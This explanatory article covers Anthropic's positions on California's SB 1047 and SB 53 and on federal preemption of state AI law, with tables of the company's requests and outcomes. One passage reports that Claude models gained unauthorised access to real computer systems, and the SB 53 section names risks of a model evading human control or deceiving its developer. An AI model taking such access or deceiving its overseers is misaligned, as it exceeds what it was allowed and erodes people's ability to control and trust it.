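# Anthropic's positions on state AI bills and federal preemption

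## How state and federal AI law fit together, and how companies take positions on bills

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its shares began trading on the stock market in the autumn of 2026, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists political advocacy among the company's purposes, along with careful engineering and publishing safety methods that competitors can copy. Anthropic also publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and which safeguards it applies as they grow more capable. The policy is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. Binding rules have to come from a legislature, and since 2024 Anthropic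 has taken public positions on several state bills and on federal proposals to override state AI laws.

### Why the laws come from the states

American states have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare without permission from Congress, and they have used it freely on AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that opposes many of the resulting measures, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

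Only a few state bills concern the most powerful models. California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a less strict successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026.

Members of Congress have introduced bills on chatbots, elections, financial scams and a general national framework, but few have come near enactment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This is partly because the Trump administration has pursued deregulation since 2025 and wants a light national law that would override burdensome state ones. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that congressional Republicans have largely followed the president's lead. The Senate's rules are another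 obstacle, since most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said that states stepped in because Congress had not acted, at a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

This may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and the president can still veto bills.

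A developer usually sells the same model across the whole country, so one large state's rule can shape what people get everywhere, which is why the industry is interested in a federal override. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said on the same panel that companies need one consistent standard. He pointed to state laws that require age verification while restricting the data companies could use for it. Fiefia answered that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

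### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts derive the doctrine of preemption from that clause. Under this doctrine, federal law can displace state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts preemption cases by how a court finds that Congress meant to displace state law.

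**Express preemption**, the simplest kind, occurs when a federal statute contains a clause that explicitly displaces state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". The reach of such a clause depends on its wording. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that this one left the great majority of state aviation law untouched, and that a ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes" would have been out of the question at the time.

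**Field preemption** does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is the standard example. A state may not add its own radiation safety rules for reactors, even if they don't conflict with federal law, although in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new plants on economic grounds.

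**Conflict preemption** arises when nobody can obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that making Honda liable under state law would obstruct that policy.

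*Geier* matters for AI bills because the Court found the driver's suit preempted even though the car safety statute's express preemption clause did not cover it. The statute also had a savings clause, a provision that protects some kinds of state law from displacement, but that did not prevent preemption. A federal AI bill might therefore displace state law that its preemption clause does not cover. Judges sometimes start from a presumption that Congress did not mean to override the states' ordinary powers, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently.

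Congress can preempt state law, as can agencies acting under authority Congress has given them, but a president cannot do so by order alone. An executive order of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already preempts some state AI rules by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. By late November 2026 Congress had not written any of these moves into statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

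### A moratorium and a federal standard

Congress can use an express preemption clause either to bar state regulation without replacing it, or to replace state rules with national rules on the same subjects.

The 2025 moratorium was of the first kind. It began as a clause in the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, and would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill contained no federal safety duties for AI developers to replace the state laws it suspended. Hung (2026), writing about a Portland city ordinance, describes the clause as a threat to any local voice, whereas ordinary preemption would remove only conflicting rules. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, after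 its supporters had tried to save it by shortening it to five years.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and large ones to undergo outside audits. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still enforce laws of general application and laws on how companies offer and use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the bar to affect SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 most, and warns that the line between regulating development and regulating products is unclear. For instance, a chatbot law may appear to regulate a product but force a developer to change how it trains the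 model.

A federal standard can also be either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from going beyond the federal rule, while a floor overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set a ceiling in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting by barring "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn that ceiling into a floor. Someone can therefore oppose a moratorium and favour a federal standard without contradiction, so describing a position takes more than saying whether it is for or against preemption.

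### Who the laws cover

Legislators who worry about catastrophic risk want their bills to cover a few companies and exempt thousands of others, so they set numerical thresholds, one for computing power and usually one in dollars.

The compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. In most of these bills it is 10^26, which legislators took from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, then multiplying by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. If an AI chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips at full speed would take 10^7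 seconds, or just under four months. Real clusters run well below full speed, so they take longer.

The laws set their thresholds by the total number of operations used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, instead explains the thresholds in operations per second, a measure of speed that engineers call "FLOPS."

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for danger, and better methods can produce the same abilities in a model below the threshold. The EU's AI Act addresses this by letting regulators designate smaller models individually. CSIS found three models above the American threshold of 10^26 in public estimates as of May 2026, none of them a Claude model, and about fifteen more between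 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish their figures, so the true number above the threshold is probably higher.

The money threshold is there to spare universities and small firms. Its form varies a good deal:

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Revenue or spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Above 10^26 operations | Training compute costing more than $100 million |
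| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York), as signed | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| HB 4668 (Michigan, pending as of June 2026) | None | More than $5 million in compute on the model and $100 million on all models in 12 months |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | Above 10^26 | Above $50 million in revenue, for any frontier duty |
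| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | "Very large models" | Above $500 million in annual AI revenue, or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |

Under SB 53, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue, and has some duties on that basis alone. If it also meets the revenue test, it is a *large* frontier developer and has more duties. The figures for Anthropic's own framework come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The "or" in the framework's financial test matters because a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no customers would escape a test of revenue alone.

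### Taking a position on a bill

Companies, unions and campaign groups state their positions on bills in letters to legislators. In California, the usual positions are *support*, *support if amended*, *oppose unless amended* and *oppose*. Committee staff list the registered supporters and opponents in the analysis that members receive before they vote.

An organisation can request the same changes to a bill under either "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". The difference matters if the bill's author refuses. An organisation that registered "support if amended" has withheld its support but has not committed to opposing the bill, while one that registered "oppose unless amended" opposes it until the changes are made.

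Letters have the most effect on a bill's wording while it is in committee, because the author can still accept amendments and the committee can insist on them. At that stage of SB 53, for example, legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025, then removed it before the final version. By the time of a floor vote, the wording is mostly settled, and a letter mainly influences how legislators vote. If the bill passes, it goes to the governor, who in California can sign or veto it but cannot rewrite it. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it. In New York, the governor can negotiate changes with legislators as a condition of signing a bill, and RAISE reached its final form through such an agreement.

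When a legislature makes changes that a company requested in a letter, the letter may not have been the cause. Dozens of organisations write about a contested bill, and their requests often overlap.

Congress keeps no comparable tally of positions, and companies advocate there in less formal ways. A company may testify, let a sponsor quote its praise, or issue a statement about what Congress should do. Anthropic issued such a statement, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. A company can also draft legislation itself, as Anthropic did in 2026. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Drafting is the earliest stage at which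 anyone can influence a law, and normally the least visible. This draft leaked in October, and after safety advocates protested, the company said that it would revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Anthropic's positions by date

| Date | Subject | Position | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Support if amended | Company letter |
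| 21 August 2024 | SB 1047, after amendment | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Company letter to Governor Newsom |
| 5 June 2025 | Ten-year federal moratorium | Opposed | Amodei's article in *The New York Times* |
| July 2025 | Transparency rules at any level of government | Proposed its own framework | Company proposal, compared with state bills by CSIS |
| 8 September 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Support | Company announcement |
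| 10 June 2026 | Federal preemption | No blocking of state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks | Sunil |
| June 2026 | Federal rules for the largest developers | Proposed the Advanced AI Framework | Baker Botts |
| 2026, undated | RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Names both among laws it has advocated | Policy page of Anthropic |
| By October 2026 | Its own draft federal bill | Would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Baker Botts |
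| 20 October 2026 | The same draft, after the leak | Will revise it | Stanciuc |
| 30 November 2026 | Principles for federal legislation | Federal law as a minimum, with stricter state rules allowed | Gupta |

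## SB 1047 and the "support if amended" letter

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and sent it to the Assembly, the lower house. A June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It also lists several industry associations as opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce.

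### The bill as it stood in July 2024

Anthropic's letter addressed the 3 July 2024 text of SB 1047, formally California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That version applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state agency could change the compute thresholds, but not the $100 million threshold.

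The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. A catch-all clause covered other "grave harms" of comparable severity.

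Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and have a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework). The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to name the tests and results that would justify this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer had to follow the protocol as written. Before release, it had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

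The bill also required developers to have a senior officer certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, to have an outside auditor check it. They had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The certificates and reports would go to a new Frontier Model Division, which would also issue safety guidance, charge fees and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Developers had to "consider" the guidance but did not have to follow it.

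The Attorney General could sue over any violation. For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The state could seek these penalties without showing any harm. A court could order a model modified, shut down or deleted only if it had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

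In its analysis, the Assembly committee called basic risk assessments the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect and noted that developers already claimed to carry them out.

### What Anthropic asked for

Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill "in its current form". It promised support if legislators made all the changes it requested, but said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

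The company agreed with what it called the bill's safety core. It thought frontier developers should have a protocol, describe it honestly to the public and have an incentive to make it work. It also wrote that, without regulation, the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state penalise a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred. The state would have to know what an adequate protocol contains, and Anthropic argued that nobody knew this yet. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If officials wrote standards at this stage, they might choose the wrong ones and lock the industry into them.

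Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would not judge the contents. If a developer's protocol fell short of best practice and materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that because developers can train a model to refuse destructive requests, they have a duty to look for dangerous uses and take reasonable steps against them. Courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the attack. Anthropic described the proposal as mostly a clarification of tort law, under which people sue for injuries.

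To put this into the bill, the company asked legislators to limit pre-harm enforcement to three situations:

- a developer fails to develop, publish or implement a protocol;
- a developer makes materially false statements about its protocol;
- there is an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic also wanted a clause making the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It argued that the state would have less to enforce and would no longer need the Frontier Model Division. It considered the division's mandate vague and expected its staff to lack experience building frontier models. It proposed that the existing Government Operations Agency take over the compute and cost thresholds, with the power only to raise them.

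Anthropic also asked legislators to remove provisions that it thought had little to do with catastrophes. One required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. Another required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, which Anthropic said duplicated federal rules. Anthropic also wanted to limit whistleblower protections to reports of false statements or of failure to follow a protocol, because it feared that the broader wording would encourage spurious complaints and leaks of trade secrets. Finally, it wanted to remove the duties on contractors, a term that it said could include food vendors.

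The remaining proposed changes were smaller. Anthropic said that a developer could not describe every test precisely before a training run that might last months, and that one provision might stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. It objected to the perjury penalty, the catch-all clause and possible liability for authorised military uses. It argued that a developer should publish a redacted protocol rather than file one with the state. It also proposed a higher threshold for treating a fine-tuned model as new, and secure storage as an alternative to deletion. It asked for 15 days to report incidents because a 72-hour deadline could distract the people dealing with them.

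### What legislators changed

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of that month.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to three situations | Partly adopted | Most penalties on developers require harm or an imminent risk, but the Attorney General can seek an injunction over any violation |
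| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted | Quality is one of four factors, all "relevant but not conclusive" |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and allow thresholds only to rise | Partly adopted | The division is gone, but the Government Operations Agency can change the compute thresholds in either direction and set binding audit rules |
| Delete the uniform pricing rules | Adopted | The section is gone |
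| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | Refused | The checks stay, with smaller fines |
| Narrow the subjects that whistleblowers can report | Refused | Employees can report an unreasonable risk even if the developer has broken no law |
| Remove whistleblower duties on contractors | Partly adopted | Contractors need not run their own reporting channels, but they may not silence or punish employees |
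| Relax the demand for repeatable tests | Partly adopted | The detail moves from the protocol to later test records |
| Allow outside testing before the developer's own assessment | Adopted | Developers can use a model for "reasonable evaluation" before they complete the pre-release duties |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Adopted | An officer signs an ordinary statement of compliance |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations | Partly adopted | The definition has no such exclusion, but duties give way where they strictly conflict with a federal contract |
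| Delete the catch-all category of harm | Refused | It stays |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly adopted | Developers publish it and also send it to the Attorney General, who can demand the full version |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | A flat $10 million, on top of the compute threshold |
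| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly adopted | The text no longer mentions deletion, but does not rule it out |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused | 72 hours |

Legislators adopted four of these sixteen requests, partly adopted eight and refused four. They also replaced "reasonable assurance", which Anthropic had criticised in its letter, with a duty to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in tort law.

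Some changes made the bill stricter. Annual outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish redacted audit reports. The final text also dropped the rule that a court could order a developer to change or shut down a model only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The amendments therefore made it harder to fine a developer before harm occurred but, judging by the wording of the two texts, easier to get an injunction.

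### A skipped test under three versions

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model. In its protocol, the developer promised to test whether the model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The developer skips the test and releases the model. No harm follows, and there is no sign of an imminent threat.

Under the July bill, the developer has broken the law because it did not implement its protocol as written. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation. An officer who had knowingly certified compliance could face a perjury charge. The court could not order a shutdown. The state could also sue on the ground that the protocol itself was too weak, even if the developer had run every test it promised.

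Anthropic's letter is inconsistent about whether the state could penalize a developer, before any harm occurred, for skipping a test in its protocol. The summary limits enforcement before harm to whether a company publishes its protocol and tells the truth about following it, so a developer that openly admitted skipping the test would not be penalized. The detailed list of changes also covers failure to "implement" a protocol, which would let the state act. The list is the better guide because it sets out what legislators were to write into the bill. Anthropic did not ask for smaller penalties, so the $20 million maximum might have survived. But a developer could have avoided a penalty by leaving the test out of its protocol, and the state could not have objected.

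The final bill still required the developer to follow its protocol, but the Attorney General could not obtain a civil penalty for this violation unless there was harm or an imminent risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to run the test. The auditor would also have to report any violation it found, and the public would see at least a redacted version of the report. The final bill was therefore more lenient on fines for this violation than Anthropic's own detailed request, but it gave the state more influence over the protocol's contents because the protocol still had to meet the standard of reasonable care.

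### Whether liability deters the largest harms

Liability is a weaker deterrent when a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. For example, a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would be worth $10 billion to society (1 percent of $1 trillion), but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $200 million (1 percent of $20 billion), because the developer would be bankrupt after paying the first $20 billion. The threat of liability therefore gives the developer too little reason to pay for the precaution.

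A large developer could pay for $500 million in damage, the bottom of the bill's range, so liability would give it roughly the right incentive if a court could trace the damage to its model. That incentive weakens as the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, so liability is weakest against the disasters that worried the bill's supporters most.

A bankrupt company would also lose its future profits, and its managers presumably do not want to cause mass deaths, so the real gap is smaller than in the example. But these motives exist without any law, and Anthropic itself considered existing incentives inadequate.

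How well liability deters a developer also depends on what the developer believes. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that honest sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will not fear liability for one, and if it is wrong, other people will be harmed too.

Neither version of the bill did much about this. Both directed courts to look past corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid liability, which could help victims reach an affiliate's money but would not increase the total available. Neither required developers to carry insurance. In August, Anthropic mentioned insurance regulation as another possible source of incentives, along with private regulators who would have a stake in preventing catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay something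 for the risk in advance, although insurers also have limited funds.

Enforcement before harm occurs avoids the judgment-proof problem because the state can penalize a developer while it is still solvent. Its weakness, as Anthropic pointed out, is that officials may not know which precautions work. They need much less expertise to check whether a developer kept its own promises, and Anthropic's detailed list allowed them to do that. The main disagreement was over whether the state could call a protocol too weak. For harms that a developer could pay for, Anthropic had a good case for leaving that judgment to the courts afterwards. For much larger harms, liability alone is not enough, and someone outside the company needs to check the protocol's contents, even if they sometimes get it wrong.

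### The letter to Governor Newsom

Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August, before the final votes. Anthropic (2024) now judged the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". The benefits it listed were requiring developers to have safety protocols and be honest about them, a clearer standard of care, and more investment in safety research. It expected the cost of compliance to be manageable for companies like itself.

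Anthropic had doubts about the powers that remained in the bill. The Government Operations Agency would issue guidance on protocols and set binding rules for auditors, who would then judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic worried that this combination could bring back the prescriptive enforcement it had opposed. It thought the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred could also lead to overreach. It complained that legislators had not addressed its objections about customer checks, incident deadlines and whistleblowers.

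Amodei warned that serious misuse of AI could be possible in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. He proposed adaptable rules for now, and thought prescriptive ones might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had better established practices. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who he thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

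Amodei offered his assessment of the bill only to help inform Governor Newsom's decision, and did not ask him to sign it. The press still took the letter as an endorsement, as in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*.

### The opponents and the veto

Other large developers were less favourable. OpenAI argued in an August letter that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed (Fortune, 2024). Meta, which lets other developers download and adapt its Llama models, said it shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill would harm innovation and open-source AI. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*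 (2024). Microsoft told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it had not taken a position.

Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed the bill. According to Campus Technology, opponents argued that the thresholds and liability rules would burden smaller developers, and that the state should regulate specific misuses rather than models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, asked how a developer could shut down a model that others had already downloaded. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which largely resolved this problem. Open-source developers still had reason to worry about liability for what others did with their models.

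The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Eight California Democrats in Congress had already urged Newsom to veto it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a developer was deploying its model in a high-risk setting. None of Anthropic's requests would have met these objections. The company accepted a threshold based on compute and cost, and wanted the state to be able to raise it but not lower it.

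### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

The TechCrunch article *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that legislators had taken Anthropic's advice and left the state with less power over AI laboratories. The texts support much of this. The state lost its specialist agency and most of its power to fine developers before harm occurred, both of which Anthropic had asked it to give up. Critics can add that Anthropic made its support conditional on a long list of changes, got many of them, and then sent the governor a letter with almost as many doubts as benefits, when OpenAI and Meta already opposed the bill. A plain request to sign would have carried more weight.

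Anthropic had promised support only if legislators made every change it requested, so its August letter went further than its commitment required. KQED described Anthropic as the first major generative AI developer to publicly signal willingness to work with Wiener on the bill. The amendments also moved audits earlier and widened the power to seek injunctions, so they did more than weaken the bill.

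Wiener rejected the charge. He called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and others, but he did not claim to have conceded everything. He told KQED he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while California faced a large budget deficit. "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak," he said. By his account, the deficit gave the state a separate reason to drop a new agency, so Anthropic's letter was probably not the only cause. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

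Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill after it was amended. He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers. He was right that Anthropic's main requests concerned the obligations of large developers, but he understated the changes. The higher threshold for fine-tuned models helped smaller developers, and the bill no longer allowed most fines before harm occurred, which was a substantial concession.

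## SB 53 and the case for transparency rules

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts how California should regulate frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish more about their safety practices and independent outsiders would check their claims. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, requires developers to publish this information but omits most of the outside verification.

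### How disclosure works as regulation

A transparency rule requires a developer to publish what it will do about a risk and later report what it did, but does not set a level of safety. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a stated level. When the developer releases a model, it publishes a summary of the results. Anyone can then check whether the summary includes the test, whether a high score led to safeguards, and whether the developer promises less in this year's framework than in last year's. They can also compare the framework with other developers' frameworks.

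Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether the developer ran the test well or reported the score honestly. They would need the test records or access to the model to check.

A developer may keep its published promises because the state can fine it for breaking them, because employees who know the truth can report it, or because customers and legislators will react badly. Bommasani and colleagues expected public comparison to start a "race to the top" in safety, but only if third parties verified what companies disclosed. As a warning, they cited cigarette companies, which paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful even though their own research confirmed it. Bommasani and colleagues also argued that AI developers do not fully understand their own models, so even an honest company can disclose only part of the risk. They wanted legal protection for independent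 researchers because developers' terms of service often forbid safety testing, but SB 53 does not include that protection.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025) proposed transparency rules for use at state, federal or international level. Anthropic argued that agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop and that methods for testing models go out of date within months. In the meantime, it wanted the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish test results and safeguards for each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would also help whistleblowers because existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts. Anthropic gave examples of companies the rules might cover, such as those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital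 spending. The proposal did not include outside audits.

Two days later, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 from a narrower bill into a disclosure bill for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Wiener credited the working group, whose report had appeared three weeks earlier. The amended bill had much in common with Anthropic's proposal, but both could have drawn on that report.

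### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, concerns the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The 50-person threshold includes serious injuries, although legislative summaries of the bill mention 50 deaths.

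The threshold of 10^26 operations counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, and applies as soon as training begins. The $500 million revenue threshold uses the previous calendar year's figures, including those of affiliates. A large frontier developer, which exceeds both, must do the following:

- **Publish and follow a safety framework.** It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it prevents theft of its models. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
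- **Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model.** This summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- **Report on models it uses internally.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessments.

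Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

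SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. SB 53 would require a report of such a break-in only if it injured someone, caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

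SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger even if the developer has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have only California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations, including violations of SB 53. SB 53 therefore does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualified.

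Civil penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A large developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but the penalty section does not mention them, so they face no fine under that section for neglecting those duties.

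A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. If a promised test would delay a profitable release by a week, the fine alone would give the company little reason to run the test. The law therefore relies heavily on publicity and on the company's wish to avoid a lawsuit from the state.

### How it differs from SB 1047

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
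| --- | --- | --- |
| Main financial threshold | Model cost more than $100 million to train | Developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Quality of the safety framework | Developer must take reasonable care | Developer decides, but must cover the listed topics |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
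| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must describe its use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
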